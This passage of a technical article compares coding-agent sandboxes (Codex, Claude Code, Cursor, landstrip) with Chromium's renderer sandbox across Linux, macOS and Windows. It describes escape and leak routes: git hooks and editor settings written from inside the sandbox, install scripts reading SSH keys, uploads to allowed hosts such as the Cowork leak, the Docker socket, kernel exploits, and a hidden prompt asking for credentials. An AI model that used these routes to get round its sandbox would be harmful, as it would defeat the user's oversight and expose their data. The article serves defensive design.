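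An agent in Zed can ask the user for more access, but never for permission to write to `.git`, because the agent could then add hooks that run outside the sandbox. Codex also makes `.git` read-only by default. In both, a sandboxed command can run `git status` but can't complete `git commit`. In a linked worktree, an extra working copy that shares one repository, Claude Code lets git write to the shared `.git` directory, except for its hooks and configuration file.

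### A sandbox modelled on a browser tab

Jarkko Sakkinen, who wrote the agent sandbox landstrip, argues that a coding agent is a bit like a web browser, so its sandbox should take its process model from a browser tab. In his view, most other agent sandboxes took the obvious route of using containers. Landstrip uses Landlock and seccomp on Linux and needs no container, so it can run in automated build systems that are already inside one.

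A coding agent resembles a browser renderer in that both handle material from strangers. Like browsers, landstrip leaves access decisions to a separate process that the untrusted code can't alter. Sakkinen stresses that the agent and the sandbox are separate executables running as separate processes, so they don't share an attack surface.

The resemblance has grown in later versions of landstrip. In version 0.3.0, as Sakkinen described it at the time, a supervisor decided on `bind` and `connect` calls while Landlock handled files. According to *landstrip 0.17.36*, the supervisor can now also intercept `openat` and `openat2`, identify the file a program is trying to open and check it against the policy. Landstrip uses this when Landlock can't express the whole policy. For example, a user can forbid writing to any file that matches a pattern. The supervisor checks the name at each attempt,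 so the rule also covers files created after the command started, whereas Codex's masks can only cover files that exist beforehand.

This is close to the broker that Chromium gives its utility processes and to the one in Firefox. It is less like Chromium's renderer. Developers changed the renderer's code to request files explicitly, but nobody can do the same for git, npm and every install script.

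The README doesn't specify whether the supervisor opens files itself or lets the original call continue after the check. Letting the call continue would bring back the gap between checking a name and using it. Landlock enforces the fixed paths either way, so the gap would mainly affect the rules that depend on the supervisor.

Landstrip's filter allows system calls by default, unlike the renderer's allowlist. Apart from the calls it sends to the supervisor, the filter in version 0.4.0 (source on Docs.rs) blocks only certain kinds of socket. These include UDP and raw internet sockets, and "netlink" sockets, which programs use to exchange information with the kernel. Compilers and package managers can open files and start programs as usual.

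A policy for Ana's project might read:

```
filesystem:
  allowWrite: |
    /home/ana/shop
  denyRead: |
    /home/ana/.ssh
network:
  allowNetwork: false
```

The policy lists no system calls. Landstrip turns it into Landlock rules that grant access to what is around the forbidden directory but not to the directory itself. The policy format is a subset of the one used by Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a package built on the same mechanisms as Claude Code's sandbox. A sandbox based on containers and one based on a browser tab can therefore start from the same policy.

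When landstrip blocks a file operation, it can report the path, the system call and a suggested change to the policy. In the README's example, a shell tries to create `/repo/out` with `openat`, and the suggested change is to allow writes to that path. Chromium's crash reports identify a forbidden system call so that a developer can decide whether to allow it in renderers, whereas in landstrip's case the system call is already allowed and the user needs only permission for the file.

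## Do macOS and Windows lead to the same result?

A seccomp filter can't read file names, so the Linux designs might reflect that limit more than any difference between a browser and a shell. We can check this on macOS, where the sandbox can read file names and both Chromium and Codex use it. Windows has neither seccomp nor the macOS sandbox, so OpenAI had to build Codex's Windows sandbox from other parts.

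### How a Seatbelt profile works

A profile for Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, is written in a dialect of the programming language Scheme. Apple has no official documentation for the format, so Chromium's *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* explains it to the browser's own engineers with this example:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath (param "USER_HOME_DIR")))
```

The second line denies any operation that no other rule allows. The third allows reading files under the user's home directory. The program that applies the profile supplies the directory's real path as a parameter.

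According to *sandboxing on macos*, a system library compiles the profile and passes it to a kernel extension. If the profile doesn't allow an operation, the program gets an error and has to handle it. The extension also logs the refusal, and macOS may produce a report that shows which code made the attempt.

A Seatbelt rule names both an operation and an object, so it can let a program read its source files but not the user's private keys. A seccomp filter can't do this. Seatbelt rules can also name local ports, system services and kernel settings.

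As on Linux, a sandboxed process can still use any descriptor it had before, according to Chromium.

### What Chromium allows a renderer

Chromium builds a renderer's profile from two files. One applies to every type of sandboxed process (Chromium, 2017), and the other, *renderer.sb* (Chromium, 2017), adds the rules for renderers. The developers still edit both files. The renderer rules below come from version 139.

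The shared file denies everything by default and allows a process to execute only its own executable. Neither file allows a process to fork, so a renderer can't create a child process.

A renderer can read system libraries, fonts, time-zone data, certain preference files and the browser's own files, but not the user's documents. It can write to very little besides a log file and `/dev/null`, and it can make outbound connections only to two local sockets for system logging.

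The macOS profile is looser than the Linux sandbox in one respect. It lets a renderer read the metadata of every file on the machine, such as size and dates, because a common library function for resolving paths needs that access. On Linux, a renderer can't reach any file by path.

Programs on macOS read many facts about the machine, such as its memory size and number of processors, through an interface called `sysctl`. Chromium allows a renderer to read 46 of these values by name, and any others whose names begin with `hw.perflevel`. The renderer may change only one, which V8 uses when deciding how many threads to run.

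Neither file has a rule for an individual system call, although the language they are written in supports such rules. The default refusal evidently doesn't cover system calls, because a process couldn't run without making any. It also doesn't cover process information, device properties or settings stored in the machine's firmware, so the renderer rules begin by explicitly refusing access to these.

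The short list of system calls is therefore a feature of Chromium's Linux sandbox and not of renderers in general. On macOS, Chromium's developers list operations and objects instead, which also limits how much kernel code a renderer can reach. For example, the macOS profile names the three kinds of device-driver connection a renderer may open.

### What Codex allows a command

Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an outside analysis of Codex's source code, quotes much of the profile that Codex used in February 2026. That profile also denies everything by default, but it then allows a command to execute any program and create any number of processes, which inherit the profile.

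Wiesen, the OpenAI engineer who worked on the sandbox, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that commands can read files almost anywhere by default. Users can choose a narrower setting, such as the example in OpenAI's *Permissions* that limits reading to the project and the system files that common developer tools need.

Codex writes the rules for changing files when it starts a command. For Ana's project on a Mac, the main one would amount to this:

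```
(allow file-write*
  (require-all
    (subpath "/Users/ana/shop")
    (require-not (subpath "/Users/ana/shop/.git"))
    (require-not (subpath "/Users/ana/shop/.codex"))))
```

Other rules allow writing to temporary directories. In a linked worktree, `.git` is a file that points to a repository elsewhere, and Codex makes that location read-only too, according to OpenAI's *codex-core*.

| | Chromium's renderer | A Codex command |
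|---|---|---|
| Default | Refuse | Refuse |
| Starting programs | Only its own executable, with no new processes | Any program, with any number of processes |
| Reading files | System files, fonts and the browser's own files | Almost everything |
| Writing files | A log file and `/dev/null`, with minor exceptions | The project, temporary directories and `/dev/null` |
| Connections | Two local logging sockets | None, unless the user allows them |
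| Signals | To itself | To any process in the same sandbox |
| System settings | 46 by name, and one group | A list of the same kind |

If a user turns on Codex's network proxy, the Seatbelt profile on macOS allows connections only to the proxy's port on the same machine. On Linux, Codex needs a network namespace, two helper processes and a filter to do this. Seatbelt also lets Codex approve particular local sockets, which Codex's Linux filter can't do. OpenAI limits these sockets to outgoing connections.

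### A browser's profile under a shell

Codex's profile is partly derived from Chrome's. *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, 2025) shows that a comment in the profile introduces one rule as "Added on top of Chrome profile". It's unclear which Chrome profile this refers to, but Codex's profile shares some text with the renderer rules, including a comment about preferences and the rule for writing to `/dev/null`. Its list of system settings ends with the same three entries as Chromium's.

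This makes the macOS profile a fairly direct test. OpenAI's developers applied an allowlist written for a browser to a developer's shell. They had to let the shell start programs and read and write files, and users then kept finding smaller things missing from the list.

Hao added his rule because of a short Python script that started a second process and shared a lock with it. macOS implements such locks with a semaphore, a kernel object that processes use to take turns, and Chrome's profile had no rule for semaphores. Python therefore failed with "Operation not permitted" when it created the lock. Hao asked ChatGPT whether allowing semaphores was safe, concluded that it was, and asked his colleagues to look closely.

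Terminals also needed a rule. Codex may create a terminal before it applies the sandbox, and that terminal can lack a permission that macOS gives to terminals created inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *feat: update sandbox policy to allow TTY* allowed the relevant requests so that interactive shells would detect that they were running in a terminal.

Blocked access to system settings has caused a series of problems on macOS. Some tools failed silently because they couldn't read details of the processor. Others guessed the processor type wrong and installed Intel programs on Macs with Apple processors. OpenAI's *Added seatbelt policy rule to allow os.cpus* allowed access to the missing settings. Its author thought the only possible added risk was from bugs in the kernel code that returns the values, and considered those unlikely.

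A user of the programming language Mojo found that its compiler crashed in Codex's sandbox whenever it couldn't read the sizes of two processor caches. *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS* identifies the settings as `hw.l1dcachesize` and `hw.l2cachesize`. Chromium's list has both names with `_compat` on the end but not the plain versions, which a renderer evidently doesn't need.

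Browsers' lists of allowed settings need additions too. In *Revise sandbox to allow necessary sysctl calls*, Fulgham (2024) proposed allowing two more settings in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. He knew from telemetry, data sent back by running copies of the software, that normal use required them. WebKit's developers could learn this from the one program they were confining, whereas Codex's developers learned about Mojo's compiler from someone who uses it.

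### The zsh failure on macOS 26

Even the shell itself can need a setting that isn't on the list. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that every sandboxed command failed with no output on macOS 26.5. The user's shell was zsh, the default on macOS. The report includes a small profile that reproduces the problem:

```
(version 1)
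(deny default)
(allow process-fork)
(allow process-exec)
(allow file-read*)
```

Under this profile, bash printed a line of text as usual, while zsh exited before running the command. The user traced the difference to four `sysctl` settings that zsh reads at startup and that are not in Chromium's list, including `hw.targettype` and `hw.osenvironment`.

A reply in the thread confirmed that zsh needs access to such settings and that the small profile stops it. But Cursor's profile allows more settings, and zsh worked under it on the test machine. The user later wrote that the problem had gone away, though no one had found its cause. The case therefore shows how a short allowlist can break a standard shell, but it doesn't establish that Cursor's list did.

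The profile in the report is permissive by a renderer's standards, since it lets a process start any program and read any file. It still fails because it blocks a harmless query for hardware information.

### Cursor's choices on macOS

Cursor considered three alternatives to Seatbelt, including App Sandbox, which Apple designed for Mac App Store applications. Using it would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, even those the agent had just compiled. Haugland and colleagues thought signing would add a lot of complexity and create a new danger, because a program that an agent had written or altered could inherit the trust users place in Cursor.

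Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, so they would not have helped developers building Mac applications. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

Apple deprecated Seatbelt's command-line tool in 2016, but Cursor chose it anyway, partly because Chrome and other important software still depend on Seatbelt. Cursor generates a profile from the settings of the project and the organisation, and from the user's list of ignored files. These are two of its rules, slightly simplified:

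```
(deny file-write* (regex "^.*/\.git/config$"))
(deny file-write* (regex "^.*/\.git/hooks($|/.*)"))
```

They protect the parts of a git repository that can make git run other programs. Unlike Codex's rule, they don't cover the rest of `.git`, so they wouldn't stop `git commit` from saving its data.

### Three Windows mechanisms

AppContainer is the native Windows sandbox for applications. It gives a program a set of named capabilities and blocks access to resources outside them, so developers have to know in advance what the program will need.

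A restricted token limits a process's access by identity. Every Windows process has a token that records its user and privileges. A program can make a restricted copy of a token and start another process with it. If the copy includes an extra list of identities, Windows checks each access against both the user's normal permissions and the list, and allows it only if both checks succeed.

Integrity levels rank processes and files as low, medium or high, with a few other levels. A process can't write to a file with a higher level, even if the file's ordinary permissions would allow it.

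On Windows, Chromium runs its renderers with a restricted token that gives them access to almost nothing, and at a lower integrity level than ordinary programs. Chrome can also put them in an AppContainer. Chromium turns off the windowing and graphics system calls in its renderers, which is the nearest Windows equivalent of its Linux system-call filter.

### Why OpenAI rejected the ready-made options

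When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command or let every command run without restriction. He considered AppContainer first because the operating system enforces it. But Codex runs shells, git, Python, package managers and any other program the agent decides it needs. He concluded that AppContainer suited much narrower work than "let an agent operate like a developer".

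Windows Sandbox, a separate product despite its general name, starts a fresh virtual machine and discards it afterwards. It can run almost any software, but Codex has to work on the developer's real project with the tools already installed, and someone would have to set these up again inside the virtual machine. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

Integrity levels looked simpler. Codex could run commands at the low level and mark the project as low too, and Windows would then block those commands from writing anywhere else. But the mark would also let any other low-integrity process on the machine change the developer's code, and Wiesen considered that too broad a change to make to somebody's working files.

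Haugland and colleagues at Cursor came to much the same view of Windows, saying that most of its existing sandboxing tools are "tailored to browsers" and don't support general developer tools. Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2 and is working with Microsoft on better native support.

### What OpenAI built

Wiesen's design uses a type of restricted token that applies the second check only to writes. Commands can still read what they could read before, but Codex controls where they write. A full restricted token would also have applied the check to reads, so the compiler would have failed when it tried to read its first header.

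For the second check, Codex creates an identity called `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no real user. It gives this identity permission to change the project directory and any others the user has chosen, but explicitly denies it permission to change `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside those directories.

The token's list also contains the login session and "Everyone", which stands for all users. If a folder's permissions let Everyone write to it, the second check succeeds too. This is probably why Codex warns about such folders, which OpenAI's *Windows* says the sandbox can't fully protect.

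Network access was harder to restrict because Wiesen wanted a sandbox that needed no administrator rights, which ruled out new firewall rules. The first prototype instead set environment variables so that common tools would send their traffic to an address where nothing was listening. This stopped many tools from connecting, but a program that ignored the variables could still connect, so Wiesen decided the protection was too weak.

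Windows Firewall could block connections, but it couldn't target only Codex's processes because its rules can't match the extra identities in a restricted token. A rule for `python.exe` would also block Python outside Codex, and a rule for the developer's account would block the developer's own connections too.

OpenAI therefore gave up on avoiding administrator rights. With the user's approval, Codex now creates two local Windows accounts, one for commands with network access and one for commands without it. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. To run a command, Codex takes these steps:

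1. It starts a small runner program under one of the two accounts.
2. The runner makes a write-restricted copy of its own token.
3. The runner starts the command with that copy, and the command's child processes stay within the same limits.

The runner is necessary because Codex, running as the developer, couldn't reliably start a process with another user's restricted token.

Running commands under separate accounts stopped them from reading many of the developer's files, because Windows users normally can't read each other's profile directories. Codex therefore has to add read permissions for the developer's profile, the Windows directory and the places where programs are installed. If it misses a directory, the user can grant access to it with a command.

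OpenAI keeps the earlier prototype as a fallback for machines where company policy blocks the new accounts or firewall rules, but describes it as weaker. Users can also run Codex in WSL2 with the Linux sandbox.

### Linux, macOS and Windows compared

| | Chromium's renderer | A Codex command |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Empty namespaces and a short list of system calls | Chosen mounts, a network namespace and a short list of refused calls |
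| macOS | A Seatbelt profile with few files and one executable | A Seatbelt profile with any executable, wide reading and chosen places to write |
| Windows | A token with access to almost nothing, and a low integrity level | A separate account, a token that limits writing, and a firewall rule |

On Linux, macOS and Windows, a renderer can open very little for itself and depends on the browser process for the rest. On all three, Codex lets commands start any program and read widely, but limits where they can write and what they can connect to. The difference between the two designs is therefore not specific to Linux. The evidence is somewhat narrow, coming mainly from one browser and one agent, but Cursor's developers made similar choices on macOS and had similar objections to what Windows offers.

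macOS does add a qualification. Codex's Linux filter allows every system call it doesn't list, whereas its Seatbelt profile refuses by default, so it is an allowlist for a developer's shell. It works because its most important entries are broad. A single rule for executing programs covers every compiler and test runner, including those that don't exist yet. The trouble with semaphores and cache sizes came from the parts where the profile still lists small items one by one, as a browser's does.

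The systems also differ in how easily a sandbox can change. On macOS, Codex can write a new profile for each command and leave the user's files as they are. Bubblewrap's mounts on Linux likewise last only as long as the command. On Windows, Codex changes the permissions on the user's files, which can be slow in a large project, and a new rule may require going through the files again.

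## What do file and network rules stop, and what do they leave exposed?

On Linux, macOS and Windows, coding agents mainly restrict which files a command can change and which hosts it can reach. These rules are good at preventing some kinds of harm to the user's data, but their default settings leave gaps, and the rules do little to protect the kernel.

### Three cases under default settings

Suppose an agent is working on Ana's project in `/home/ana/shop`. The table shows what happens in three cases under the default rules of Claude Code, with its sandbox turned on, and of Codex:

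| What goes wrong | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken command deletes files outside the project | The sandbox blocks it | The sandbox blocks it, except in temporary directories |
| A package's install script reads a private key | The script succeeds | The script succeeds |
| A command sends data to an allowed host | The data leaves, but the list is empty until the user approves a host | The data leaves, but only if the user has turned on network access |

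### A mistaken deletion

Suppose the agent tries to delete old build output but gets the path wrong and targets `/home/ana/photos` instead. The command fails because that directory is outside the writable area. It would also fail if a malicious script had supplied the path. A rule about location works well here because builds rarely need to delete anything outside their own project.

The rule doesn't protect the project, because the agent has to edit it. The same mistake could delete Ana's source code. Codex keeps `.git` read-only, so she could restore anything she had committed, but she would lose the rest. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to commit often. For folders without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

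File rules can't protect data on a server either. A command that deletes a remote database might not change any files on Ana's machine, so only the network rules could stop it.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can by default ask to run it again outside the sandbox, and the protection then depends on Ana noticing the wrong path. Administrators can turn this option off. Claude Code also asks before running an `rm` command aimed at the home directory, even in the mode that runs other sandboxed commands without asking.

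### A script that reads a private key

Suppose a package in Ana's project has an install script that reads `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. Claude Code's default rules allow this, and Anthropic warns that they leave SSH keys and cloud credentials readable. Codex's default rules allow similarly broad read access.

The script still has to send the key somewhere. In Claude Code, Ana approves the package registry's host so that npm can work, but a connection to the script author's server needs separate approval. In Codex, npm can't download anything until she allows network access. If she turns on the network but not Codex's proxy, which is off by default, commands can connect to any host, so the script can read the key and send it to that server.

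Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network rules. Without network rules, a command could leak the user's SSH keys. Without file rules, it could change the system to regain network access.

Stricter rules on reading files would help, but ordinary tools need many files outside the project, such as git's settings and the compiler's headers. According to NVIDIA's January 2026 *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, sandboxes often need files such as `~/.zshrc`, the zsh start-up file, to reproduce the developer's environment. Sometimes a tool needs a file that holds a secret, as git does when it pushes over SSH with a key stored on disk.

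Claude Code lets Ana hide her home directory and make an exception for the project:

```
"denyRead": ["~/"],
"allowRead": ["."]
```

This protects the key, but it hides her git settings and any compiler she has installed in her home directory. She would have to add exceptions until her tools worked again. Blocking only the directories that hold credentials is easier, and Anthropic suggests this to organisations. NVIDIA recommends blocking all reads outside the project except those a task needs, such as reading one particular SSH key.

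Commands that follow these rules can still read some secrets. Projects often contain passwords or access tokens in `.env` files. Commands also inherit environment variables, which may include credentials, although Claude Code has a setting that removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials. The surest protection is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. Codex's cloud version removes them before the agent starts, and Claude Code's web version keeps git credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox.

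### Data sent to an allowed host

Many developers will want to allow `github.com`, where they keep their code. But anyone can open an account there, so a command could upload Ana's files to a stranger's repository, and a proxy that checks only the host would allow the upload. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data leak out, and that its built-in proxy can't guarantee where data ends up because it relies on the host name a program supplies.

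Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had this kind of leak. An outside report showed that Cowork could upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account, because its network rules had to allow Anthropic's own service. Anthropic concluded that allowing a host means allowing everything a program can do there. Cowork now has a proxy that passes requests to the service only if they carry credentials issued for the current session.

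Anthropic could add this check because it runs the service and knows what a legitimate request looks like. It does something similar for git in Claude Code's web version, where a proxy checks that a push goes to the configured branch. To make such checks for every service a developer uses, a proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and understand each service's requests.

For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) keeps a list of expected domains and also blocks `pastebin.com`, a text-sharing site. These rules limit where data can go, but not what a command can do at an allowed domain.

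### Hooks and editor settings

Git hooks are inside the project, so a rule that allows writes anywhere in the project would let a harmful command write one. The hook would then run with all of Ana's permissions the next time she committed from her own terminal. Editor settings carry the same risk because they can specify commands for the editor to run.

Cursor's macOS profile blocks writes to `.vscode`, which holds a project's editor settings, and to most of Cursor's own settings directory. It also protects `.cursorignore`, because an agent that could edit this list of ignored files could make those files readable again. Claude Code also blocks changes to its own settings files. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to protect an agent's configuration files from changes, even changes the user approves. It notes that a harmful hook setting in a shared repository could affect everyone who clones it.

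Write protection doesn't help if harmful settings are already in a repository when the developer downloads it. Anthropic has fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user agreed to trust a folder.

A sandbox also can't protect every file that Ana will later run, because the agent needs to edit source code, tests and build files. If Ana then types `make` in her own terminal, whatever the agent wrote runs with her full permissions, so she has to rely on reviewing the changes first.

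### The Docker socket

Docker's background service usually runs with administrator rights and accepts requests through a local socket. Anyone who can use that socket can start a container with access to the machine's files. The service runs outside the agent's sandbox, so the sandbox's file rules don't apply to it. Anthropic therefore warns that giving a sandboxed command access to the socket effectively gives it access to the whole machine.

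A Chromium renderer also relies on the more privileged browser process to open files for it, but that process treats the renderer's requests as untrusted and checks them. Docker's service is designed for users who already have permission to control the machine.

Claude Code requires `docker` to run outside the sandbox. Developers can therefore use it in their tests, but they have to check the commands the agent gives it.

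### Fewer interruptions

The companies that make coding agents have published figures on how often a sandbox saves users from an interruption, but those figures don't measure how many attacks or accidents it prevents.

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It didn't explain how it measured this or how many people were involved, and its own engineers may not be typical users.

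Anthropic later reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It believes people pay less attention to each prompt the more they see, so fewer prompts could make the remaining ones more useful. The 93% figure doesn't prove this, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more. They may have been watching the overall work instead of checking each command.

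Haugland and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. They gave no method and didn't say whether the two groups had similar tasks. Most requests still ran outside the sandbox, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 40% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 84%, because the first is about stops and the second is about permission prompts.

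These figures are better evidence that the rules suit developers' work than that they keep developers safe, because a sandbox with very loose rules would also cause few interruptions.

Testing whether a sandbox makes agents safer would require giving them the same harmful instructions with and without it. Anthropic's exercise, which hid a request for credentials in a prompt, measured only how often Claude complied. Under Claude Code's default sandbox rules, Claude could still have read the credentials, but it would have needed approval to send them to a new host, and the employee who had pasted in the prompt might well have given it.

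### What the kernel still exposes

Codex's filter permits `keyctl`, which uses the kernel's key store, and `userfaultfd`, although ai-jail blocks both. Some of the several hundred calls that Codex permits need privileges an ordinary command lacks, but many don't.

File rules don't reduce this exposure much. A mount namespace changes which files `openat` can find, but the kernel still runs its own code to look for them. If that code has a bug, a command may be able to trigger it with a file in the project.

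Creating the namespaces can involve a trade-off too. Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs, presumably because these let ordinary programs reach more of the kernel's code. Anthropic tells users to add an exception for bubblewrap, but the exception doesn't cover the commands bubblewrap runs.

NVIDIA lists kernel vulnerabilities, which can undo every rule, among the risks that remain after a company adopts its mandatory controls.

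### Google's findings on `io_uring`

The ideal measure of a narrow filter's value would be the number of past kernel bugs it would have blocked. Google's records of rewards for kernel exploits are a partial substitute, because they show how much researchers relied on one feature that a filter can remove.

Google (2023) reported in June 2023 that 60% of the past year's submissions to its exploit reward programme had exploited `io_uring`. It had paid around $1 million for these exploits, out of $1.8 million paid since the programme began in 2020. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences used `io_uring`. Google had received 42 exploits when Koczka (2023) announced the findings to a security mailing list in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*.

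Google decided that only trusted components should use `io_uring`. According to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*, Google disabled the interface in ChromeOS and used a seccomp filter to block Android apps from using it.

A filter that blocked the three `io_uring` calls would have stopped 60% of that year's submissions as written. It wouldn't necessarily have reduced successful attacks by 60%, because some researchers would probably have found bugs elsewhere in the kernel.

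`io_uring` seems to have become more secure since then. Google allowed it again in its exploit contest from December 2024 to February 2025, for up to five submissions. In *The io_uring Promotion in kernelCTF And Two Vulnerabilities Analysis*, u1f383 (2025) counts three vulnerabilities and calls `io_uring` a much harder target than before.

Reports of bugs have continued since that one short contest. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel io_uring Futex Request Use-After-Free Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) describes one that could give an attacker control of the kernel. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVD37V09* reports another flaw in `io_uring`. Claude rated it high severity, but the entry shows no rating from the kernel's maintainers.

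Sandboxes can now also filter individual `io_uring` operations. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, explains that a sandbox that needed filtering previously had to refuse the interface altogether. Axboe, who maintains `io_uring`, added the filters, which Corbet (2026) described in *Task-level io_uring restrictions* while they were still in development. Thorsten Leemhuis reported that they became part of Linux 7.0.

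Codex and several other agent sandboxes already block `io_uring`, so their denylists give them much the same protection against attacks through `io_uring` as Chromium's allowlist gives a renderer. The sandboxes' developers could write this rule because they knew `io_uring` was a feature to block.

### A bug that nobody had listed

Copy Fail, a bug in the kernel's cryptographic interface, shows the danger of unknown kernel bugs. The security firm Theori disclosed it on 29 April 2026. According to Docker (2026), it affected kernels going back to about 2017 and could let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that another researcher disclosed two related vulnerabilities eight days later.

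Programs reach the faulty code in Copy Fail, a Linux vulnerability, through a special type of socket that Docker's default filter allowed. Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* reports that the default seccomp profile in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, didn't block it either.

Chromium's renderer filter blocks every `socket` call, so it closed this route without anyone needing to know about the bug. Codex's filter also closes it when the network is off, because it then permits only local sockets. A denylist that restricts only local sockets, or no sockets, would have left the route open.

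To close the gap, Docker's developers first made the filter refuse the special socket type. An older system call can create the same sockets, but it takes the type from memory that the filter can't read, so they blocked that call entirely. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some Windows programs run on Linux through Wine.

Docker then allowed the older call again and moved the restriction to AppArmor and SELinux, two access-control systems in the kernel. These check the socket when the kernel creates it, whichever call the program used. They work only on machines that have them turned on, so Docker also kept the filter rule.

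The proper fix is to update the kernel, but Ubuntu had no fix available when Docker published its account on 27 May. Until one arrived, a narrower filter could reduce the risk. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* recommended using seccomp or a similar system to block untrusted programs from using these sockets.

### How much does the missing filter matter?

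The case for putting file and network rules first is that most of the likely harms don't depend on a kernel bug. In Anthropic's credentials exercise and in the Cowork leak, the data left through ordinary file and network operations. Any system-call allowlist that let developers work would have allowed those operations.

Anthropic's experience with its own products also supports this. It found that seccomp, virtual machines and gVisor (which places an extra layer between programs and the kernel) were dependable. The part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself.

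NVIDIA's security team makes network limits and write protection mandatory but only recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the user's. OpenAI's description of how its staff use Codex covers writable paths, permitted hosts and approvals, but not system-call filtering. None of these companies argues outright that a tight filter would be of little use; that is an inference from their incidents and priorities.

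One reason to take the kernel more seriously is the code that agents run. Anthropic says developers already run `npm install` from untrusted sources several times a week. Although NVIDIA puts other protections first, it warns that code in a sandbox can attack a shared kernel directly and take over the whole machine. Docker's developers expect more kernel vulnerabilities.

AI may also make those vulnerabilities easier to find. According to Xint, the Theori team that discovered Copy Fail, a human researcher had the initial idea, and the team's AI-based tool then examined the kernel's entire cryptographic subsystem in about an hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* identifies the researcher as Taeyang Lee and says he reported the bug to the kernel's developers on 23 March.

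A person chose where to look, so this doesn't show that a coding agent would find such a bug by itself during an ordinary task. But Anthropic says more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. In April 2026, it judged that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage to be released. A hostile package also doesn't need a new bug if the user hasn't installed the latest kernel updates, because it can exploit a known one.

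The evidence supports fixing the file and network rules first, because they address harms that need no exploit and that companies have already seen. A script that can read a developer's keys and connect to any host can steal them without attacking the kernel. Adding a narrow system-call filter would help a developer who hides her keys and allows only a few hosts more than one who keeps the defaults, because an attacker would have more reason to use a kernel bug to get around the stricter rules. The filter would also help more on a shared build server, where control of the kernel would expose other people's work.

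## Can a tight system-call list be recovered for a shell?

One way to try to get a narrow system-call filter for a shell is to use researchers' tools that work out a separate list for each program. Many of these lists are about as short as the renderer's, but the method fails for programs that run code nobody has seen yet. The other way is to put a fixed program between the shell and the host's kernel and filter that program instead.

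### Lists from traces

The simplest way to derive a list is to run a program, record its system calls and allow only those. The recording misses anything the program didn't happen to do at the time. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Confine*, found three examples in the web server Nginx:

- Nginx uses `unlink` to delete old cached files, but only once its cache is full.
- It uses `lstat` only when a visitor asks to see the contents of a directory.
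- It uses `getsockopt` and `getsockname` only when an administrator replaces the running server with a newer version without dropping connections.

A server with a filter made from a trace could therefore run normally for weeks and then fail when its cache filled up. *B-Side* (2024), a paper on a tool for analysing compiled programs, treats even one missing system call as unacceptable in production.

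Better recordings can reduce the problem. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) runs containers in simulated environments to expose behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. This could improve the list for a container whose programs are known in advance.

### Lists from compiled code

A tool can also find system calls by reading a program's machine code without running it. DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, in *sysfilter*, do this in five steps:

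1. The tool finds every shared library that the program loads, including the libraries' own libraries.
2. It works out which functions the program could reach from its starting point.
3. It finds the instructions in those functions that make system calls.
4. It looks back from each instruction to find the call number that the program puts in the processor's register.
5. It turns the numbers into a seccomp filter and attaches a small library that installs the filter as the program starts.

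The second step matters because the C library contains code for nearly every system call. A tool that counted all of that code would produce a list that allowed almost all of them.

It is also the hardest step, because programs often decide which function to call at run time. The tool assumes a program might call any function whose address it stores, unless only unreachable code uses that address. The resulting list includes some system calls the program never makes, but it should rarely omit one the program needs.

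These are the main results from three tools:

| Tool | What the researchers analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | About 30,000 compiled programs from Debian, a Linux distribution | Half need 90 or fewer of 347 calls |
| Confine | 150 Docker images | More than half can do without at least 145 of 326 calls |
| Chestnut | 18 applications | The tool blocks 302 of 349 calls on average when it has the source code, and 288 when it has only the compiled program |

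A typical Linux program needs about as many system calls as a Chromium renderer. DeMarinis and colleagues found that about 45% of programs never start another program, and that the longest system-call list for any program had 215 calls.

Programs also kept working under these lists. DeMarinis and colleagues applied their filters to 411 programs, which then passed about 38,500 tests. In *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020), Canella, Werner and colleagues ran a website for six months on a filtered copy of Nginx, which handled around 100,000 requests without attempting a forbidden call.

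The effect on kernel security is more mixed. DeMarinis and colleagues took 23 known kernel vulnerabilities and counted how many programs used the system calls involved. Ten of the vulnerabilities involved calls that more than half of the programs needed, such as `clone` and `setsockopt`, so filters for those programs would have left the calls available. The lists did better against bugs in rare calls such as `ptrace` and `bpf`, which fewer than one program in 200 used. But ai-jail's denylist already blocks both, so it already provides part of the benefit of a derived list.

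### A formatter

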